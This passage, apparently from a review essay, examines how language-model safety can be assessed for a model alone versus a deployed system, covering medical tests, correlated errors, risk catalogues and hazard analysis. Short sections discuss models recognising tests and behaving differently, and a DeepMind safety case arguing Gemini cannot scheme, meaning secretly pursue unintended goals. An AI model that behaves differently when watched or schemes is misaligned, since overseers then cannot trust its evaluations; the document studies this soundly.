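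*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this ability directly. It points out that most medical tests of LLMs start with an already organized case, whereas a doctor must first get the facts from the patient. Its own test checks whether a model asks the key questions before advising and whether it corrects a patient's unsafe plan. The test covers models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. An assessor can run such a test without a finished product. It would address the problem of missing information, but not the problem of users ignoring correct suggestions.

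Unrealistic tests can understate how well a model performs. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test partly determines how often health chatbots appear to misjudge the urgency of a case. A low score on an artificial test, like a high one, is therefore an unreliable guide to results with users.

### The same illness in a patient's words

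Even when a patient includes every fact, the wording can affect a model's answer. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a Gemini model retell each of 1,000 MedQA cases in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial and work pressure, and a patient who talked about family and tradition and described symptoms through metaphor. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

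Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters then answered the questions. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the patient under pressure and 53.1% with the patient who used metaphor. On average, the models gave 26% more wrong answers with the patients' voices than with the clinician's. Larger models were more accurate overall, but their accuracy did not fall noticeably less than that of smaller models.

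In one case, the clinical version of a dementia patient's history included "no hallucinations", while the patient's version read "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Eight of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease when given the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's version. These models apparently treated the denied symptom as present.

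The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details such as a home remedy, so wording may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Singh and colleagues found no link between the size of the drop and length or the number of added details. In 84 retellings, the Gemini model mistakenly attached the whole original case to the patient's account, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice. But no real patients wrote these accounts, and the models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots.

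Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap. Having the model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical case and answer from that version cut the gap roughly in half and raised accuracy on patients' accounts by 3.9 points. But the rewritten case sometimes contained plausible details that the model had made up. A product maker could add this step without changing the model, and a test of the model alone would then no longer measure how the product performs.

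### The same answer for different people

An answer can also be safe for one reader and unsafe for another. Advice to skip breakfast to lose weight, for example, could harm someone who takes insulin. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and finance. They had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular user whose profile it was given. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote the profiles.

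Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". With the profile of a highly vulnerable user, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". With the profile of a user with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was slightly too cautious for these users.

Users may not fully solve the problem by describing their circumstances. In a second experiment, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question, and the gap did not fully close. This was true whether they added the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention.

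One model assigned these scores, and the researchers did not validate them against a large set of human ratings. The model may give a lower score after reading about debt, illness and isolation, however good the advice is. The two-point drop is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the advice would do, but it is a good reason to doubt any single safety rating that assumes an average user.

### How a false claim enters a decision

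Experiments can also measure how false claims affect the people who read them. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies, with 295 and 242 participants, in which people chose a medication after reading standard information and an AI's reply containing false claims of varying severity. More severe falsehoods changed participants' understanding of a risk and the weight they gave to how quickly a drug worked and how long it lasted. They also made participants more likely to confuse the AI's claims with what they had read elsewhere, especially when the AI had invented a causal mechanism.

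In the second study, participants explained their decisions aloud. When the AI's falsehoods were more severe, participants used more of its claims in their reasoning, relied less on the original evidence and questioned the reply less. The effects on what they later passed on to others were more limited.

All participants had access to the standard information, so having a correct source did not fully protect them. The results also suggest that counting false statements is a poor way to measure danger. An invented explanation of why a drug is risky may do more damage than a wrong date because people can use it as a reason. An assessor could also record the kind of each falsehood, but would still need experiments with users to decide how much weight to give each kind.

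### Inputs that are rare in tests

Long, emotional or incomplete messages may be common among users and almost absent from a test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how badly this can mislead an assessor who sees only a model's outputs. Let *ε* be the share of test inputs of some troublesome kind, *δ* their share in actual use, *L* the increase in the model's error rate on them, and *m* the number of randomly drawn test questions. In the worst case, any estimate of the error rate in use will be wrong on average by at least

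(*δ* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*.

Suppose rambling accounts of symptoms make up one in 10,000 test inputs but one in five messages from users. One model makes no errors, and another gets only these accounts wrong, every time, so its error rate with users is 20%. A test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of containing no such account, in which case both models get the same score. By the formula, an assessor's estimate of the error rate with users must be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average. In this example it is off by about 9, because an assessor who cannot tell whether the rate is 0% or 20% can do no better than guess something in between.

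This is a worst-case result, not a measurement of real models. A practical remedy is to include rambling accounts in the test, but the assessor has to know that users write them. The company that runs the chatbot is more likely to know this than someone assessing the model alone.

### Models that recognise tests

Models now often recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with users. Monitoring models in use could reveal such a difference, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

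cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic gave 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 a high score for awareness of the test, but cheema found little information on how far, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. These audits examine a model's conduct, so the figure does not show how often models recognise factual quizzes.

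A model cannot gain a fact it lacks by recognising that it is being tested. If it correctly answers new questions without web search, it can produce those answers whether or not it recognises the test. But recognising the test could change how careful the model is, such as whether it declines instead of guessing, or questions a blood test that does not exist. Rates of declining and of accepting false claims are therefore less certain than scores for knowledge. An assessor could check for this effect by mixing test questions with real users' messages on the same subjects and comparing the answers.

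## What can be judged without a system: the argument from safety engineering

Some safety engineers argue that even with better tests, nobody can judge a language model's risks until someone has said what the model is for. Other researchers reply that a fault in a widely used model can affect every product built on it, so waiting for a product before assessing the model is too late. Each argument holds for some claims about a model but not for others.

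### The operating envelope

Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operating envelope, or operational design domain, from self-driving cars. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow, so its engineers write down the conditions they designed it for and look for hazards within them. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf thinks it is similarly unproductive to insist on evaluating general AI models for every conceivable task.

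For an AI system, Khlaaf's envelope covers the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, the assets at stake, and characteristics protected by discrimination law, such as age or disability. The assessor goes through the combinations and asks what could go wrong in each. Khlaaf lists 17 fields, eight main roles for people and 19 protected characteristics, and these alone give 2,584 combinations. Choosing human health as the field leaves 152. A team could assess that many, though it would be a lot of work, and describing one hospital's summariser would rule out many more.

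Khlaaf criticises lists of harms, including the 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues, because they don't show how a harm would arise in a particular field, what would follow from it or how probable it is. Catalogues do leave these things out, but an operating envelope doesn't supply the probability either. One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns an image classifier that misses skin cancer in patients with darker skin because its training data included too few of them. It is rated "2B", meaning critical severity and probable occurrence, but no data support the "probable". Khlaaf calls estimating such likelihoods an open problem and leaves it outside the paper's scope.

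Khlaaf also gives an informal example that names no application but rates biased output from a language model as critical, with a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The paper's own argument implies that nobody could check that likelihood. The envelope is more convincing as a way to make a probability measurable. A hospital can examine 1,000 summaries and count the errors that reached a patient, but nobody can draw a fair sample of everything people might do with a model.

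### What a model cannot see

Misuse is a different reason not to assess the model alone. A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, point out that the email itself may be an ordinary message about a project deadline. The harm is in the web page or the file, which the model never processes.

Suppose a million people ask a model for a persuasive email about a deadline, and 1,000 of them are fraudsters whose requests look like everyone else's. If the model refuses 90% of the requests, it turns away 900 fraudsters and 899,100 honest users. More training cannot improve this ratio, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also think a company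 can detect misuse more easily afterwards, when an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account.

They make a similar argument about disinformation. According to research they cite, true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false material did. A campaign could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context itself, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help deceive people.

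The argument is weaker when the purpose of a request is clear from its text. A model can refuse to write an email that impersonates a named bank and asks for passwords, although a careful fraudster would ask for something vaguer. The burden that refusals place on honest users also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as an exception to their rule, but withdrew the example because a model has no information about whether the subject consented. They still accept that a developer may reasonably refuse to generate any nude images, since this burdens honest users far less than refusing to write any emails.

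Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they exclude harms from relying on wrong legal or medical advice. For such harms, they write, "studying models makes sense", and they mention an investigation in which most models often gave wrong answers about elections. When a chatbot invents a side effect for a drug, the statement is false whatever the user's purpose. The essay's title therefore suggests a broader conclusion than its argument supports. The argument is a strong objection to certifying that a model cannot assist a disinformation campaign, but not to measuring how often a model makes things up.

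### Reliability and safety

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe draws on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in software-dependent systems. In this tradition, a single part can be reliable, but safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who use it and the rules they follow.

Dobbe argues that a reliable part is not enough to make a system safe, and is not always necessary. An accurate face-recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. A weather model used in aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because pilots receive new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. Likewise, doctors may catch most of the hospital summariser's errors if they always read the original notes first, but even a perfect summary is dangerous if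 it appears in another patient's file.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) adds that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC's guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on society's values. AI companies' published safety frameworks instead compare models with thresholds the companies chose. Singhal calls this security, because it shows that a model stays within limits its owner set. A company could comply fully with its framework while a product built on the model remained unsafe.

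Dobbe and Singhal are right to object to calling a model "safe", because a developer who does so is making a claim about hospitals it has not examined. Tests of the model are still useful, since engineers who design a whole system need to know how its parts behave. Dobbe accepts that assessors can analyse reliability at the level of the model, but even this may not be true of language models. In the *DRNOISE* experiments, the same model did far better with different instructions, so a reliability figure describes a model together with its instructions.

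Dobbe also recommends avoiding general-purpose AI in many safety-critical settings and building something simpler. Leveson's "curse of flexibility" explains why. Physical materials limit what engineers can build, but software has no such limits, so designers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the program should do. For example, a hospital could use a conventional program to copy the allergy field into every summary unchanged. It would not invent an allergy, but it would still copy a wrong one and would miss any allergy mentioned only in free text.

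### Faults that every product inherits

The best argument for assessing the model first is that products built on it share its faults. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani and colleagues (2021) use "foundation model" for a model that others adapt to many tasks, and argue that its developer has a greater duty of care than an ordinary developer. They warn, in a passage quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025), that the model's defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream".

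Suppose training has left a model prone to misread "NKDA", a common abbreviation for "no known drug allergies", as the name of a drug. If 200 suppliers build hospital software on this model, all 200 products may make the same mistake. Each supplier could add an instruction that explains the abbreviation, but only after discovering the problem. The developer could correct the model once for all of them. Singhal contrasts this shared mistake with an institution in which several people examine an important decision and one can catch another's mistake. Copies of a model cannot check each other this way because they have the same defects. Reliability engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures.

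However, adapted models do not necessarily inherit a foundation model's faults. Bommasani and colleagues themselves called for more research on whether such faults cause uniform failures across adapted versions, since whoever adapts a model may remove the unwanted behaviour. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports that sharing training data seemed to make different systems more likely to treat the same person the same way, which partly motivated its later tests of shared models.

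Recent figures suggest that models inherit security flaws, but that this inheritance is concentrated in a few models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examines 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 136 of them (0.8%) had served as the base for other models, but those 136 had 419 derivatives, 50 of which came from a single model. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, and only 57 of those parents were also flagged, so most of the flaws had no visible origin in a flagged parent. These figures cover security flaws, not false statements, and having a flawed parent does not prove that a derivative has the same flaw.

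### Do different models fail together?

A hospital might try to avoid sharing faults with its neighbours by choosing a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The study used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and examined cases where both models in a pair were wrong.

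| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer, average across pairs | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

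Larger groups of models can also fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%), about two and a half times the share predicted from the correlations between pairs. The estimate is imprecise because 17 is a small number of problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

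Two models can miss the same questions without a shared cause, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 80% of a test right. Half of the questions are easy, and both models always get them right. On the hard half, each model is wrong 40% of the time, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 16% of the hard questions, or 8% of the whole test. An analyst who knew only each model's 20% error rate would expect both to be wrong on 4% of the test if their errors were independent, and might conclude that the models had copied each other's mistakes.

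Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to data from the same two leaderboards. Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper by Kim and colleagues. When the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each question, the correlations became much smaller, and some became slightly negative. But this method can also hide a real connection between models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the method attributed the models' shared mistakes to hard questions, and the correlation disappeared. It returned when they added models from other companies. They could not determine whether hard questions or a real connection explained the shared mistakes in the full collection.

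When the models at two hospitals both miss a patient's allergy, the cause makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to anyone who wants to prevent the next case. If both models learned the same error from the same web pages, better training data could correct it. But if the handwriting in the notes is illegible, every model may fail, and the hospitals have to change how staff keep records.

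Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how much protection a second model provides. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

In the earlier example, two hospitals' summarisers each miss an allergy in one out of 1,000 sets of notes. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the answers of different open models. If the summarisers' errors were correlated to that degree, both would miss the allergy about once in 4,000. That is a quarter of the rate for a shared model whose errors always coincide, but 250 times the rate for independent errors. The correlation comes from models that judged whether statements were true, so the figure for missed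 allergies could be quite different.

Choosing models from different families helped little in their study. In one set of measurements, based on the models' internal activations, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share was slightly higher for models from different families. The models' individual error rates accounted for about half of the shared errors, so a more accurate second model may be a better choice than one that only comes from a different family.

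Shared models may also do less damage than these figures suggest. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had ranked people at random. But random ranking is a strange ideal, because 20 employers that all judged applicants perfectly for the same job would agree completely and leave 75% without an interview. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes it more likely that the same people are shut out, and conclude that the practice is less problematic than its critics think.

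### Where to act and where to measure

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to improve safety by changing the model and sometimes by changing the system or the setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either approach are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that training models to refuse harmful requests is not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

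Much of the remaining disagreement comes from treating where a risk can be reduced and where it can be measured as one question, though the answers may differ. Suppose a model's invented side effects lead to 40 harmful decisions a year in one product and two in another. If the developer halves the rate at which the model invents them, and the questions and the users' behaviour stay the same, the figures fall to 20 and one. The developer can expect harm from this error to fall by half in both products without knowing how much it was causing in either.

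A test of the model is better evidence that a new version is an improvement than that it is safe. Even the conclusion that it is an improvement holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people ask, and if people don't become so confident in the better version that they stop checking its answers.

### A part without a vehicle

Car manufacturers have long bought parts from suppliers who did not know which vehicle would contain them. ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier states assumptions about how the part will be used and assesses the part under those assumptions. The company that builds the vehicle then has to check that the assumptions hold.

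This looks like a promising model for system-agnostic assessment, but in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) warn that it is difficult in practice. Their example is a flat electric motor that one of them had advised on. A carmaker might put a motor on each wheel, combine one on the rear axle with one on each front wheel, or use motors only at the back. If a motor on one wheel cuts out, the car may pull to one side, while losing the only motor on the rear axle would cut power to both rear wheels. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one car.

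McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" for safety work on general models and "downstream" for work on a product in its setting. The same humanoid robot needs different safety measures in different settings. In a care home, it has to limit the force it uses near frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need to switch off its autonomous functions before they approach it.

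McDermid and colleagues want upstream work to produce information that downstream engineers can use. For example, tests of a model might identify general ways in which its behaviour goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One is poor performance when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers preparing a self-driving car for Germany would then ask whether German road signs differ from the French signs it was trained on, and whether any difference could lead to a dangerous route. They describe this link between upstream tests and downstream engineering as speculative, and the general classes still need a lot of work before engineers can apply them to a particular product.

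### Three assumptions about a summariser

A developer who wanted to assess a language model as an element out of context, for use in summarising hospital notes, might state these assumptions:

- The notes are in English and no longer than 20 pages, and they reach the tested version of the model with the tested instructions.
- No more than 1% of the sets of notes contain a false entry that could affect treatment.
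- A doctor compares each summary with the notes before anyone acts on it, and catches at least 90% of the errors that the model introduced.

Suppose the developer tests the model on 1,000 accurate sets of notes and finds that 20 summaries contain an error that could affect treatment. If the third assumption holds, doctors catch at least 18 of these errors, so at most two get through. If a hospital instead connects the summariser to prescription software that acts on each summary before the doctor reads it, all 20 get through. That is at least ten times as many, although the model has not changed and the developer's test result is still correct.

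The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If far more of the notes are wrong than the developer assumed, more summaries will be false, as in the earlier calculation with different shares of false inputs. The doctor will not catch these errors by comparing the summary with the notes, because the two agree. If the first assumption fails, perhaps because a supplier shortens the instructions, the figure of 20 errors no longer applies to the product.

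The motor supplier had only a few arrangements to consider. A developer whose model handles ten languages, three lengths of document and four ways of checking the output already has 120, and customers will think of others. The developer could more realistically assess a few common uses in detail and state that the results do not apply elsewhere. Customers would also need to be able to check the assumptions. "A doctor catches at least 90% of the errors" is a useful assumption because a hospital can plant errors in a sample of summaries and count how many its doctors find, whereas "users exercise appropriate care" would mainly help the developer avoid blame.

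Safety engineers often protect against a weak part by adding a second part to check it. McDermid and colleagues caution that this may fail if both parts depend on the same general model. For example, a supplier might fine-tune one copy of a model to write summaries and another to check them. If neither copy understands "NKDA" (no known drug allergies), the checker may approve a summary that misinterprets it.

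### A safety case for an undefined system

The boundary between component and system can change. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, write that the system under assessment may be a model alone or an agent that already includes software, tools and safeguards. Once engineers add further controls, that system can become a component of a larger one. An assessor can therefore start at any level but has to say which one.

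An external review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows how easily this can go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. To do so, according to DeepMind, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests showed that Gemini lacked this combination.

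Evidence that a language model cannot do something may not apply to the larger system, because memory and tools can give the model abilities it would otherwise lack. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, could not tell whether the "AI model" in the argument was just the language model or also included the software around it, its long-term memory, its tools and its safeguards. This ambiguity arose even for a claim of inability, which should be among the easiest safety claims to make about a model alone, because an assessor does not need to know the setting if the model cannot do something in any realistic one.

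The setting was also unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the document either, so the reviewers supplied their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

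The reviewers also disputed the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's losses were less than half of the reviewers' own threshold. Neither case involved a scheming AI, but both show that one change can do enormous damage without anyone hiding it, if it gets past ordinary checks.

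Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which may have fuller, unpublished descriptions of the system. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests. Most developers publish less, so outsiders cannot tell when a definition is missing.

### Claims about the technology, a model and a system

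Calling a language model safe involves several claims that need different kinds of evidence. The table sorts some of them by what an assessor has to examine.

| Claim | What to examine | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models can invent facts and repeat false ones | The technology | Examples from many models and an explanation of why it happens |
| A request's text does not always reveal its purpose | The technology | Identical requests from people with different purposes |
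| The weights contain a certain private passage | A named model | The model reproduces the passage without having received it |
| A new version invents fewer references than the old one | A named model | Both versions' answers to the same questions, with the same settings |
| The model accepts 30% of false entries in a stated test | A named model | The test, including the instructions and the source of each entry |
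| Doctors catch 90% of the summariser's errors | A system | A trial with the doctors who use it |
| Two summaries in 1,000 lead to a harmful decision | A system | Records of what staff did after reading the summaries |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | A system | The evidence above, and a decision by people who answer for the result |

For large language models in general, an assessor can mostly establish only what can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires at least a specific model, and the estimate may change with the next version. Claims about systems also require information that the developer usually lacks, such as what doctors do with a summary. Trials with users have shown that a model's scores when tested alone can be poor predictors of what people do with its output.

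Shared failures do not fit neatly into any of these groups because they involve many systems at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest dividing assessment between regulators. The regulator of a field such as shipping or medicine would assess the systems in that field, while a national AI regulator would look for failures that cross fields, such as the booking systems for every form of transport breaking down at the same time.

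## From a general catalogue to the risks of one system

A hospital that plans to buy a tool for summarising patients' notes could start with the 1,725 risks that Slattery and colleagues collected, but most of them have little to do with that task. Some methods for assessing a particular product start with a general list and cut it down, while others start with the losses the hospital wants to avoid and may not need a list.

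### Choosing from a set of cards

Derczynski and colleagues proposed recording each hazard on its own "RiskCard", which assessors can reuse for any model or product. A card describes the hazard, places it in existing catalogues such as Weidinger and colleagues', cites evidence of harm, and gives a sample prompt with a model's real output. Derczynski and colleagues recommend leaving out the model's name, because models change quickly and the sample is only an illustration.

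Two further fields help connect a card to a product. The first pairs the people at risk with the kind of harm they could suffer. The card for hate speech pairs readers with psychological harm, the targeted group with social harm, and whoever publishes the text with legal harm. The second gives the conditions for harm. A false claim does damage only if somebody presents it as true, and a model that reveals its operator's confidential instructions does damage only if the instructions are real and an outsider recognises and uses them.

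To use the cards, an assessor first writes down the product's purpose, the exact model and settings, and the interface for the tests. The assessor then chooses cards by asking who will use the product, what they will type into it, who will see the output, and who is liable if it is wrong. If nobody knows yet how the product will be used, Derczynski and colleagues allow the assessor to work through the full set.

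People then test the product by hand, card by card. They start from the sample prompt, rephrase it, repeat it, or place it inside a poem or a data file, and they record both failed and successful attempts. The paper favours manual testing over automated scoring because software misses new forms of harm and goes out of date. For example, some filters classed every message containing "toot" as profane, which caused trouble on Mastodon, a social network whose users called their posts "toots".

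Testing by hand is expensive. Derczynski later led work on garak, a tool that automates such tests and includes one for the card on quack medicine. The authors hoped that the public would keep adding and revising cards, but a March 2025 record of the repository, *Language Model Risk Cards*, shows no changes since May 2024.

A more basic limitation is that the cards have no field for likelihood or severity, so a hospital that completes a set learns how a model can fail but not which failure to deal with first. The starter list includes "bad medical advice" and the promotion of quack medicine, but repeating a wrong allergy in a summary is neither, so the hospital would have to notice the gap and write its own card.

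### Starting from the use

A hospital may not have anyone who knows enough about language models to choose cards well. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, divide the choice among people who each know part of the answer. The IBM researchers took five risks from the company's catalogue and asked a panel of five specialists when each might apply. The panel produced 14 conditions, which the researchers turned into three questionnaires.

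The example is a chatbot that answers visitors' questions at a tourist attraction. The project's owner describes the problem, the users and the people affected. Once the company has chosen a model, a data scientist looks in the developer's documentation for evidence about the model's risks. The last questionnaire checks whether the model's licence permits this use.

"Not found in the documentation" is a valid answer in the second questionnaire. If neither the documentation nor any public test covers toxic output, Piorkowski and colleagues would flag it as a potential risk, although they leave the final decision to the organisation. The rule is sensible, but developers disclose so little that it could flag nearly every risk. Someone still has to decide which flagged risks matter, and the framework omits that step.

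The researchers expect organisations to save work by reusing their findings about a model when they put it to a new use. A hospital could reuse the finding that a model sometimes invents diagnoses, but could not safely assume that it would do so at the same rate, since the *DRNOISE* experiments showed how much changing the instructions can alter a model's results.

An organisation with many products can adapt a general catalogue once and apply it selectively. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this. They recommend separating two risks only if they need different remedies, and consulting legal, product, technical and compliance staff. They point out that a maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical answers, while a company that runs a virtual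 companion may have the opposite priorities.

GovTech's own list has three main categories: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It includes political content because the public service has to be apolitical. The agency separates medical, legal and financial advice so that it can switch the tests for each on or off. For instance, it skips the medical tests for a chatbot that teaches biology, because that chatbot is supposed to discuss medical subjects.

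Goh and colleagues tested two public chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, made by combining the basic prompts with known attack methods. They suggest counting a refusal as a safe answer when an application should avoid a subject. That works for a government chatbot that should not recommend drugs, but a hospital summariser that refused to mention drugs would be useless. The tests also imitate users who try to make the chatbot misbehave, not users who make honest mistakes, such as a nurse who enters an allergy for the wrong patient.

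### Grading the job before choosing the model

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades each use of a model by the model's autonomy and the impact of a mistake. Autonomy has four levels. At the "assisted" level, the model helps users with their own text, and at the "guided" level, the user approves each suggestion. At the "supervised" level, the model does a whole task while someone monitors it, and at the "fully automated" level, nobody checks it. Impact is low, medium or high.

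A tool that suggests clearer wording for engineering requirements is guided and has medium impact, so its risk is low. A tool that tells people without legal training whether a law applies to them is high-risk. The authors call it fully automated even though a person reads every answer, because that person cannot tell whether the answer is right.

By the same reasoning, a public chatbot that answers medical questions is fully automated. *MedRiskEval* (2025) observes that patients often lack the expertise to judge the health information a model gives them, and that few safety tests assume the user is a patient. The hospital's summariser is supervised if a doctor checks every summary, but fully automated if prescription software acts on the summaries before the doctor checks them.

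This grade doesn't require test results, so a hospital can work it out before choosing a supplier. For the same reason, an excellent model and a poor one get the same grade in the same job. The framework also leaves out how many people use the tool, and Otten and colleagues say it still needs validation.

In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) describe a method they developed for the US Department of Defense for LLM systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The method uses a short list of six scenarios and adds questions to fit them to each system. They found that starting from scratch took even specialists a long time, while long lists of hazards overwhelmed the people who had to set priorities.

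For each new system, AI specialists judge how common each problem is likely to be, and people who know the work judge how much it would matter. The table gives the ratings for a fictional tool that helps analysts answer questions about business competitors. The last column shows whether the analysts list any test of the model alone.

| Scenario | Technical risk | Impact | Test of the model alone |
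|---|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High | Yes |
| A malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate | Yes |
| Users rely on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | No |
| The user cannot correct poor output | Low | High | No |
| Someone uses the system without authorisation | Low | Moderate | No |
| A harmless prompt leads to unacceptable content | Low | Low | Yes |

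The questions for the top scenario would suit a hospital well. They include whether the stored data contradict each other and how users will judge the quality of an answer. A summariser that receives two conflicting allergy lists would score badly on the first question, whichever model it uses. But the ratings are expert judgements about an invented case, so they illustrate the method without showing that it predicts real failures.

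### Starting from the losses

Charnetzki and Pomales derived their scenarios partly from published lists and partly with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004. An assessor who starts with a list checks whether each hazard applies to the product, while an analyst using STPA works backwards from what people could lose.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, explain the method in four steps:

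1. List the people with a stake in the system, the losses they could suffer and the hazards that could lead to those losses. Turn each hazard into a requirement.
2. Draw the "controllers" that are meant to enforce the requirements, such as software checks, staff and regulators, and show what information each one receives.
3. Ask how each controller's action could cause a hazard if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short.
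4. Work out why that might happen, then change the design and repeat the analysis.

They tried it on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people, including local businesses and the organisations that maintain trails, and 145 losses. These led to 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Generating hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

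One of the 50 hazards was that the chatbot might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The authors say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the analysis, but they designed controls for only three: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent to the use of their data. The trail hazard was not one of them, which suggests that finding more hazards doesn't by itself lead people to focus on the worst ones.

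The later steps were more productive. The first design included a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but the analysis showed that nobody was assigned to watch it and that an operator might start to ignore its alerts. Hong and colleagues therefore added a procedure for removing false alarms and a person to check in with the operator every month. They admit that the whole process quickly became unmanageable and could feel like paperwork.

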